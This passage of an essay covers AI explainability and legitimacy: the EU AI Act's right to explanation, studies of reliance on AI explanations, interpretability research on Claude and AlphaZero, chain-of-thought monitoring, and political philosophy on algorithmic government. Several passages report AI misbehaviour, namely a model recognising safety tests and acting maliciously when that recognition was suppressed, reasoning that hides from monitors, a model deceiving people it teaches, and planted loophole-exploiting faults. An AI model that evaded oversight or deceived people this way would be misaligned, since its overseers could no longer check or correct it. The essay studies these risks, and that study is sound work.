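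It is harder to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III will not apply to the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. But the amendments did not change the wording of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, or the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so on the face of the text Article 86 already applies.

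A lender could reply that Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until the classification rules in Section 1 of Chapter III apply. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could easily have said so if they wanted to postpone Article 86. The applicant's reading fits the list of dates better, but the amended Act doesn't specify how the provisions interact.

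She faces two further obstacles. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved is postponed too, because it is in Section 3 of Chapter III, and people are unlikely to ask about a system they don't know about. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III's starting date, unless the design later changes significantly, so a private lender that kept its old system might never owe her an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Her GDPR rights don't depend on any of these dates.

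### Do explanations improve decisions?

Experiments on explanations have mostly tested people who receive advice from an AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer law-school admission test questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

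An example shows why that doesn't help. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI is right and the person wrong on 160 questions, and the reverse is true on another 160. If an explanation persuades her to defer to the AI on an extra tenth of both groups, she gains 16 correct answers and loses 16. An explanation helps only if it persuades her more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

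In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that used either two facts about each flat or eight. Some participants saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw how it was calculated. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at predicting its estimates. But seeing a model's workings didn't lead people to follow it more closely when it was right, and it made them worse at correcting its large mistakes. They seemed to have too much information to notice that a flat was unusual.

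Later research on chatbots has found much the same. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether they were correct or not. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

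The meta-analyses are not much more encouraging. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Explanations made no significant difference to this gap. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explanation and trust. But trust is only worth having if the system deserves it, and the correlation doesn't show whether the systems in these studies did.

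This is fairly strong evidence against using explanations as a safeguard when a doctor or an official works with an AI. It is less relevant to the loan applicant. She wants to predict what the lender's model will do if she changes something, not decide whether to believe it, and for her purposes it hardly matters whether its forecast of her repayments is right. Predicting what the model would do was the only task at which the clear two-fact model helped.

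Explanations also seem to work better when people can check them easily. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). An AI suggested the way out of a maze, and people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. The loan applicant can't follow how the lender's model reached its decision, but the lender could make its explanation just as easy to check by promising in writing to approve her if she reduces her debt by €4,000 within the next two years.

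## Looking inside AI systems

A lender can rerun its model with a lower debt figure to see whether the decision changes. But this covers only the cases someone thinks to try, and it doesn't show how the model gets from input to output. Interpretability researchers study that process. If they understood it well, they could predict what a model would do in situations nobody had tested, much as someone who understands friction can warn a driver about ice.

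In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls people's ignorance of how AI models work essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Some of his reasons for ending this ignorance are practical. People can't rely on a model to tell them whether it is deceiving them, and lenders can't use opaque models for mortgages where the law requires an explanation. His last reason is that "we deserve to understand our own creations" before they radically transform our lives.

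Amodei also writes that it would be basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. A few dozen researchers could end that ignorance while the woman with failing kidneys knew no more than before, so it matters a great deal who "we" are.

In 2025 even researchers knew little about what happens inside AI models. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, its individual units, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers had learned to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to something people recognise, such as music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million would be at most 3% of them. Someone who spent a minute on each feature, day and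 night, would need 57 years to label all 30 million, so Anthropic had an AI write the labels.

### Finding a concept and testing its name

A newer method starts with words people already use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes its use on several Claude models at Anthropic.

The first step is to record the model's internal activity. As the model processes a text, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Here, *h* is the list at one middle layer.

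The next step is to work out which directions in *h* correspond to which words. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in *h* would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They average this over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

The direction for a word *w*, written *v*(*w*), is the row of *WJ* that corresponds to *w*, where *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general readiness to output "spider" from the word's role in one particular text.

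The researchers can then split *h* into a short list of named parts and a remainder:

*h* ≈ *c*₁*v*(*w*₁) + *c*₂*v*(*w*₂) + … + remainder

The amounts *c* cannot be negative, and the list usually has at most 25 words. Each part already has a name because the method starts with the vocabulary.

A name could still be wrong, so the researchers test it by changing the activity and watching the output. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it was high on the list at the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts for "spider" and "ant", left everything else in *h* unchanged, and let the calculation continue. For example, if the amounts were 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", they became 0.2 and 3. The model now answered 6.

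This applies the what-if test directly. If the model has identified the animal as a spider, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change its answer in a predictable way, and that prediction can fail. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The swap could have changed the answer directly, without changing which animal the model represented, if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers. The animal swap took effect at earlier layers than the answer swap, as expected if the model determines the animal first and then the number of legs.

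The researchers had less success when they tested whether one swap would change several answers. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the predicted answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original word had been only weakly present. Predicting about half of the results shows some understanding of the model, but not enough to certify it for use in a hospital.

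### What the words leave out

The named parts never account for more than 10% of the activity's variance, a measure of how much the activity differs from one moment to the next. Even when Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activity for a single concept, such as a country or an animal, about 93% of the variance was outside the named parts.

This small part has a disproportionate effect on some tasks, so the 7% figure doesn't measure how much of the model the researchers understand. They tested the effect by swapping one part of a concept's representation at a time. In one task, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it answered questions in two steps, like the one about the spider.

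| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five words | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The word's own direction | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept that words capture | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

Most of the remainder's effect also passed through the named part. When the researchers held that part fixed, swapping the remainder changed none of the named items and only 6% of the two-step answers.

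Other tasks hardly use the named part. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the named part "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model could also keep its lines of text to the right length while no number appeared among the named parts. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

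Suppressing the strongest named parts altogether had a similarly uneven effect. The model still recognised the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets, and its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

The method reveals some of the model's more flexible reasoning but misses most of its routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues say that a model might have practised harmful behaviour so thoroughly that it no longer shows up in the named parts, and they decline to claim that monitoring those parts is enough for safety. They also can't tell in advance which tasks will use the named parts. At some layers, the method produces lists of words they can't interpret, and they don't know whether these are noise or something they are failing to recognise.

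Still, the method has already revealed things that results alone would not have shown. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared among the named parts, though the model's output gave no sign that it had recognised a test. The model behaved well in these tests, but when the researchers suppressed those words, it sometimes behaved maliciously.

### Chess ideas that people did not have

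A method that starts with a human vocabulary will have trouble with concepts that people have no words for. It is hard to tell whether AI models trained on language have such concepts, because they learn from human writing. It is easier to tell in chess, where DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's internal activity and concepts that chess players already used. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts it had learned that were unfamiliar to chess players.

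When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with clearly worse ones. Let *z*⁺ be its internal activity at some point along the good line, and *z*⁻ its activity at the same point along a bad one. They searched for a direction *v* such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step, and among the directions that satisfied this they took the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero. Such a direction is a candidate for an idea behind the plan. (They also looked for plans that avoid something, by reversing the inequality.)

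Many candidates were useless or already known, so the researchers applied two filters. For each candidate idea, they chose an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that mostly disagreed with the finished program about positions involving the idea. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the ideas they could reconstruct better from the activity AlphaZero's games produced than from the activity human grandmasters' games produced, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

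Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these ideas. Each first worked on puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
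|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 ideas, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but a simple calculation from their published counts, treating each idea as one measurement, gives at least 0.3. The gain would be statistically significant either way, but four people is a tiny sample, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

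It's also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have picked up the particular ideas, or they may have noticed that the answers tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think the second is less likely because grandmasters already look for surprising moves all the time. A comparison group that studied unrelated moves by AlphaZero would have helped settle the question.

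In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because the pawn has moved one step forward, White can later come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. A player who is given this explanation understands the plan quite well, since she can say what would happen if the position were different.

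Yet nobody could say exactly what this puzzle had in common with the others grouped with it based on AlphaZero's activity. The researchers described the shared idea but warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. The grandmaster who studied this group improved from zero correct out of four to two out of four, so he may have learned to use an idea that nobody could state. That is a real gain for a chess player, but it wouldn't satisfy Arendt, who wanted people to be able to talk about what they are doing.

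The study is some evidence against the more pessimistic views about cognitive closure. After a little study, the best human players could learn ideas that human games don't seem to contain. But the researchers had selected ideas that another program could learn from a few examples, so they were unlikely to find one that people couldn't learn at all. Chess also has fixed rules and a program that will supply the right answer to any puzzle, while a city that wanted to learn the idea behind its housing plan would have neither.

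### New words, and models that teach

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts. Gurnee and colleagues' results illustrate the need. Their method finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that an AI will read, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". A reader who already knows the term can put them together, but an idea with no name might appear as several loosely related words, or as one of the lists nobody can make sense of.

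A new word would give people something to ask about and argue over. It could also make them feel they understand when they don't, like the boy who can repeat that faulty wiring burned his house down. A fairly simple test is to give someone who has learned the word a set of 20 new chess positions, each equally likely to involve the idea or not, and ask her which ones do. If she guesses, she has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If she does much better than chance and can also say what change to a position would remove the idea, she has learned something from the word.

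Coining the word doesn't explain how she would learn it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim et al., 2025) suggests that large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, could do the teaching themselves. People would talk with a model as well as inspecting it from outside. During the conversation, the model would build up a picture of what they know and use it to help them understand the model better. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's preferred lines but had no such exchange with it. They couldn't try their own move and see how it would reply, and Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this as an improvement.

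Kim and colleagues think this is especially useful for teaching people things that only machines know and for fitting AI into society. They admit it is hard to evaluate. It also depends on the model's cooperation, and they want to start while models are still largely cooperative and mostly don't know more than people do.

That dependence seems to be the main weakness of the proposal. A teacher who knows what a pupil believes can use that knowledge to mislead her, and the experiments on AI advice found that explanations often make people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. The pupil's satisfaction would therefore be a poor measure of success. A better test would be to ask her to predict, without the model's help, what it will do with new inputs, then run the model on them and count how often she is right. Accurate predictions would make it unlikely that even a deceptive model had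 given her a false picture of its behaviour in those cases, though it could still mislead her about cases outside the test.

### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and people can read it without special equipment. Some evidence suggests that this text reflects the model's calculation. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the named parts of a model's activity, it did much worse on the same maths problems when it had to answer at once than when it could write out the steps. They interpret this as a sign that the model was using the written text to hold intermediate results it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

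But nothing guarantees that a model writes down everything that matters. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to what the model was doing than its predecessor's. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. The company concluded that people need ways to audit models beyond reading what they write.

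The decline might continue. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until people could no longer read any of the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry standard for keeping written reasoning readable.

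Ordinary people have more to lose than researchers do if a model's written reasoning stops being informative. Researchers can still record the model's activity and swap its internal concepts. A patient who wants to know why a model recommended one implant over another would need a specialist to do this for her, and the specialist would need the company's permission to look inside the model.

### Who ends up understanding

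Suppose specialists could explain how the machine arrived at its design for the woman's implant. They might discover that it relied on a faulty measurement, which she would want to know. But their explanation would be about the machine, and she wants to know what will happen to her body if surgeons remove the implant after a year. To answer that, the specialists would have to extract something the machine had learned about kidneys and teach it to her surgeons, as Schut and colleagues taught chess ideas to grandmasters. Amodei mentions early research in this direction, in which interpretability has helped scientists understand the patterns AI models find in DNA and protein data.

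Even a complete account of each model would leave out what happens when several of them interact. For example, two landlords might let computer programs set their rents. The first program charges 5% more than the other building because its own is nicer, and the second charges 2% less than the first. Both rules are easy to understand, but each time both programs update, rents rise by a factor of 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, so they double in about 24 rounds. Inspecting either program alone would not show this. Ten systems form 45 pairs that could interact in a similar way, and a voter choosing between two housing plans needs to know what will happen to rents rather than how each program works.

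People may also not be the ones who understand. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes an effort to build data-analysis tools whose workings AI agents can interpret. For decades, researchers had designed such tools for human readers. Language models also judge how easy the tools are to interpret, and the paper leaves open how well their judgements match those of people. If this approach spreads, the explanations could improve while fewer people can understand them.

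To bring laboratory findings to the public, somebody has to put them into ordinary language without hiding what they leave out. Anthropic's simpler account of Gurnee and colleagues' research, for example, explains that most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't use the part the researchers can read. Somebody also has to connect the findings to the choices people face. A patient might need to know that the model's advice would have been different if she had been richer, but she doesn't need to know that "spider" appears at a middle layer.

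A good reply is that most people don't need to understand this themselves, as long as experts do and others can check them. Hardwig's defence of relying on experts works when the chain of trust ends with someone who understands the matter, but with the implant and the housing plan it ends with a machine. Interpretability might put a person who understands at the end of the chain, and citizens could then rely on experts much as airline passengers do.

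That requires good checks. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on Gurnee and colleagues' work, and published the replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experts included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired the research. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. But Anthropic chose the experts, and a company that wanted an easy review could choose less demanding ones.

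It helps more if people can repeat the work without asking anyone. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation of the method for programmers, sets out to reproduce a small example on a model that anyone can download. This lets outsiders test the method, but not the numbers for Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. Amodei proposes a law that would make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He doesn't want governments to require specific tests yet, because he thinks it isn't clear what the law should require. With disclosure, outsiders would at least know what a company had looked for, though they would still have to trust its account of what it found.

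Amodei also describes a check whose result anyone could understand. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. An independent body could run such trials regularly and publish how many hidden faults each inspector found. Each inspector would need many trials for the results to be reassuring. By the same 5% rule that applied to machines with a clean record, an inspector who found all of 20 planted faults might still miss up to about 14% of such faults. Faults that arise by themselves during training could also be harder to find than planted ones.

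In 2025, Amodei hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and bet that within five to ten years it would dependably diagnose even very advanced models. Gurnee and colleagues' caution in July 2026 suggests that the first goal was still some way off. If inspectors get that good, the voter could reasonably trust their assurance that the machine behind her city's housing plan isn't hiding another aim, but she would still have to ask someone what would happen to rents if the city adopted only half the plan.

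## Collective choice in a social order nobody understands

The kidney patient can refuse her implant, but a resident who votes against the winning housing plan still has to live under it. Officials will tax her to pay for it, and they may demolish her building. Good results elsewhere might justify a risk she takes herself, but when other people impose the risk on her, she can reasonably ask them to justify it. An important tradition in political philosophy holds that she must be able to understand the justification.

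### A justification for everyone

In *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism*, Waldron (1987) traces this requirement to the Enlightenment. Once people believed that an individual mind could make sense of nature, they expected to make sense of society too, and they stopped accepting tradition or mystery as grounds for authority. In his reconstruction, liberals hold that a social order is legitimate only if an intelligible justification for it is available, in principle, to everyone who lives under it. He pictures the order on trial before "the tribunal of each person's understanding". On this view, if nobody can justify the order to a particular person, it has no claim to her allegiance.

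The words "in principle" make this requirement less demanding than it sounds. A citizen doesn't have to study the tax system, as long as she could find out the reasons for it if she wanted to. Weber similarly thought modern people believed they could find out how a streetcar works if they wanted to.

Waldron connects this with the publicity condition in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which requires the principles that govern a society to be public knowledge. The condition rules out a society in which officials secretly sacrifice a few people whenever this makes everyone else happier, no matter how good the results are or how content citizens are because they don't know. Fuller's demand that officials publish their rules guards against similar secrecy.

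The city's housing plan is public, and its residents may well agree on the principle behind it, such as keeping rents low for the poorest. But in *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls thought citizens should also be able to support their general beliefs about how institutions work by methods of inquiry they share. The residents could use ordinary statistics to check that the plan lowered rents elsewhere, but they share no method for finding out why it did.

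A defender of the plan might answer that the residents would agree to it if they understood it. Waldron takes hypothetical consent seriously. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim who would have wanted the operation, though nobody may use him as a punching bag just because he would have agreed to spar. But the surgeon can name the reasons her patient would have had, whereas nobody in the city can name the residents' reasons, even though the residents are conscious and asking for them.

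Waldron also discusses whether markets meet the liberal standard. Marxists complain that people in a market society can't see how it works. A liberal can reply that economists understand how markets produce efficient outcomes, even though no planner could produce those outcomes directly. Under the stricter Marxist standard, a process is intelligible only if people could take it over and run it deliberately. The housing plan fails both standards, so people who accept markets needn't accept the plan.

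Conservatives reject the demand that each person understand the social order. Edmund Burke thought that each person's private stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on what nations had accumulated over the ages. But Burke was defending customs that people had lived with for generations, correcting some of their faults along the way, and a plan that a machine wrote last year has no such history.

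### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Algocracy is government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal scholar Danaher separates the worry that governments collect people's data covertly from the worry that people can't follow how the algorithms reach their results. The paper is about the second worry.

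Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by the wise. Estlund argues that even if some political outcomes are better than others, and some people are better at recognising them, those people are not thereby entitled to rule, because a government must justify its procedures in terms that the people it coerces can understand and accept. Danaher applies the same test to machines. He argues that people must be able to take part in a legitimate procedure and understand it. Increasing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even if the decisions get better.

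Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. Staff used to shelve books with books, so anyone could work out where to look. Now one algorithm assigns each item to any shelf with space, so unrelated products sit side by side, and another plots the route workers take to collect them. Everyone understands that the purpose is to save space and time, but no worker could fill an order without the algorithms. Danaher fears that public decision-making could come to depend on algorithms in the same way, through small steps that each look like an improvement.

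If a tax authority uses a program to pick out likely evaders, Danaher thinks citizens need to know how it does so, as well as what it is for. Respect for citizens as equals requires that they can examine and challenge the factors the program uses, though they don't need every technical detail. For example, the program might flag people whose income varies from month to month. Seasonal workers could object to that factor only if they knew about it.

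Danaher doesn't want to abolish such programs, because he thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures. An understaffed tax authority could use algorithms to collect money that pays for public services. Algorithms might also treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do, although he notes that programmers can build in their own prejudices. He therefore looks for ways to keep the benefits without shutting people out:

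| Remedy | Why he doubts it |
|---|---|
| Officials or courts review the decisions | They may be unable to follow the program, or may have to take a few experts' word for it |
| People enhance their own minds | Modest enhancement wouldn't let them follow systems that handle billions of data points |
| Citizens record officials, as officials monitor citizens | A recording doesn't explain how a program reached its decision |
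| Everyone gets a personal AI assistant | Companies and governments hold most of the data, somebody else has to build the assistant, and people may simply obey it |

He allows that some combination might work. His evidence that people would obey their assistants comes from chess teams of people and computers, which did best when the people deferred to the machine. That evidence may not apply to a citizen with a complaint about her taxes, who wants to know what to object to rather than how to win a game. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves seem to have learned from them, so an assistant that teaches may be more useful than the chess teams suggest.

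Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense, so standards for human governments may not carry over to them. The first point is plausible, and Danaher could accept it if one of those rights is a right to contest decisions. The second matters less if people put the algorithm in charge. For example, a council that owes residents reasons for demolishing their homes must still give them if it lets a program choose the buildings.

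### A just society that nobody can explain

Explanations might matter even if a government treated everyone perfectly. In the 2022 article *Freedom at Work*, Vredenburgh imagines an unjust society with trustworthy, all-knowing oracles. One of them predicts that society will be just within five years, and it is. A central algorithm now distributes benefits and burdens and administers the laws, but only the oracles can understand it. Everyone else knows that their society is just, but not why.

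Vredenburgh expects many readers to find something wrong with this society. Her earlier argument for a right to explanation can't account for that, because it was about getting mistakes corrected and unfair rules changed, and this society has no injustice to correct. She concludes that explanations of institutions have value in themselves.

Vredenburgh's account rests on a person's practical orientation, the considered attitude they take to the institutions that shape their life. This attitude may be endorsement, indifference or opposition, and it affects how they act. It can also be mistaken. A teacher has reason to endorse a school system that gives poor children real opportunities and to oppose one that keeps them poor, so a teacher who endorses the second kind is making a mistake. Vredenburgh compares a mistaken orientation to having a false friend. It is better to find out and feel differently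 about the friendship than to go on enjoying it while deceived.

People need to understand their institutions to take the right attitude toward them, for two reasons. First, they often can't see directly whether an institution is just, because each person does a small part of the work and a pleasant job may serve a bad purpose. Second, roles don't specify what to do in every situation. A teacher has to fill in what her contract leaves out from her own view of what teaching is for. Understanding why schools deserve her support is also part of supporting them for good reasons, not just a way of coming to support them.

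This is a version of Hegel's idea that free people are at home in their society. His framework includes two kinds of alienation. Objective alienation exists when institutions fail to secure the conditions for people's freedom, even if people are content. Subjective alienation exists when something systematically prevents people from grasping what their institutions are like, whether good or bad. The oracles' fellow citizens suffer only from subjective alienation. Vredenburgh asks institutions to make explanations available. She doesn't ask them to make everyone understand, because that would take too many resources and intrude on people with other things to do.

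She doesn't think that the inner complexity of algorithms is the main threat. People mostly need to know what a system is for and, sometimes, what rules it follows. If nobody should go to jail for lack of bail money, a defendant doesn't need to know why an algorithm set his bail at a particular amount.

That works well for bad institutions, because a bad aim is enough to condemn one. But vindicating an institution takes more than a good aim. A citizen who learns that the central algorithm aims at a fair distribution still can't tell whether it achieves this by means she could accept. Technical opacity may therefore be a greater obstacle to endorsing just institutions than to opposing unjust ones, which makes it a more serious problem for the oracles' society than for most present-day workplaces.

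### A driver and her app

Vredenburgh thinks isolation and loss of control do more to keep workers from understanding their jobs. One of her cases is Ayesha, who does small online tasks in Hyderabad. Uber's software compares drivers' selfies with the photos on file. When a selfie doesn't match the photo, perhaps because the driver has shaved off his beard, Ayesha may get both pictures and judge whether they show the same man.

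Workers like Ayesha often have no manager to ask and no colleagues, though many find one another through messaging apps and online forums. Some people who label images don't know that they are helping to build a database. If Ayesha knew that her answer could cost the driver a day's fares, she would have a reason to look longer at the pictures.

Uber drivers also work under an algorithm. Vredenburgh reports that Uber didn't show drivers a ride's destination or fare before they accepted it, and that it sent misleading messages about high demand to keep more of them on the road. Suppose a driver knows only that she must accept rides without seeing the destination. The company might hide destinations to stop drivers from refusing passengers who live in poor districts, or to make drivers take short rides that barely pay. She would follow the same rule and might earn the same amount either way,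 but the first motive gives her some reason to put up with the rule, while the second gives her reason to resent it and perhaps to organise against it.

The messages can mislead her in a similar way. Suppose passengers in the city centre take 100 rides an hour at €12 each, and 100 drivers share them equally, so each takes in €12 an hour. If messages about high demand attract another 50 drivers, each takes in only €8 an hour, but passengers wait less. A driver who knows this doesn't need to read the code to see whose interests the messages serve.

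The case supports Vredenburgh's claim that workers need to know purposes and rules more than technical details. It is weaker evidence that explanations have value in themselves, because the driver can use the explanation to ignore the messages or bargain with the company. A better test would be a driver who could change nothing and whom knowing would make less happy. The comparison with the false friend suggests that she would still have a reason to want the truth, but people's intuitions may differ here. Vredenburgh accepts that transparency cannot make it rational to identify with a job that has a bad purpose.

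### When institutions stop needing people

The company needs drivers, no matter how little they understand the app. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if institutions no longer needed people. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also run on human work and thought, so they tend to collapse if they neglect people's basic needs. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work and thought.

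In the economy, people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms produce what people want. About 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, people lose wages, then spending power, and then influence over what firms produce. No firm has to intend this, because firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to those that don't.

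States and cultures could change for similar reasons. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give citizens a say than one funded by taxes on their work. Machines could also replace people as artists and companions, and governments could use AI to influence what people believe and do. Each change makes the others harder to stop, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing laws and opinions.

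The loss of collective choice is mostly a loss of bargaining power. Suppose a state gets €80 of every €100 of its revenue by taxing people's work. A general strike threatens most of that revenue. If automation cuts the €80 to €5, the state can ignore the strike, even if every striker understands the tax system perfectly.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, and they think AI's opacity may hamper regulators. As people and firms come to expect automation, they invest less in human skills, so fewer people would be able to judge AI's work. At the extreme, most economic activity might consist of calculations that no human understands, in pursuit of goals that no human cares about.

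While people still have votes and wages, they could protect their position, for instance by taxing AI profits or acquiring shares in AI companies, but only if they notice that they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people grow richer while their influence shrinks, so the usual economic figures look excellent throughout. Understanding would be most useful early on, when people could still act on it, but prosperity would give them little reason to seek it.

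The argument is conceptual, and its statistics on wages and spending describe an economy in which the change has not yet happened. They show how much people stand to lose, but not how likely the loss is. Kulveit and colleagues offer proposals for slowing the process, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Voters have never understood the state

If legitimate government requires citizens to understand how it works, perhaps no large state has ever been legitimate. The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people know most of the world only through simplified pictures in their heads. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he added that nobody, himself included, had time to form a sound opinion on every public question. He wanted insiders to govern and the public to step in mainly when something went wrong. The public would then decide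 whether to support or replace those in charge by rough signs, such as whether officials were keeping to the rules.

The philosopher John Dewey answered him in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey accepted much of the diagnosis but thought that experts who are cut off from ordinary people lose sight of the needs they are supposed to serve. He compared the expert to a shoemaker, who may know best how to mend a shoe but can learn only from the wearer where it pinches. Dewey wanted citizens to be able to judge how the experts' findings bear on their common concerns, without having to carry out the investigations themselves. He thought that better reporting, discussion and education could bring this about.

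Dewey's standard is sensible because citizens can meet it without mastering public administration. But both men assumed that somebody understands the system. A resident of the city can complain that the housing plan has doubled her commute, but no official can tell her whether a new bus route would fix this or disrupt rents.

Danaher replies to a similar objection, that people already defer to experts. He regards this deference as a compromise between good results and participation, which people should improve on if they can, and he worries that control over large datasets will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. His reply seems fair, because voters' ignorance is a matter of degree, and democracies that have survived a lot of it could not necessarily survive any amount.

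### Removing those in charge

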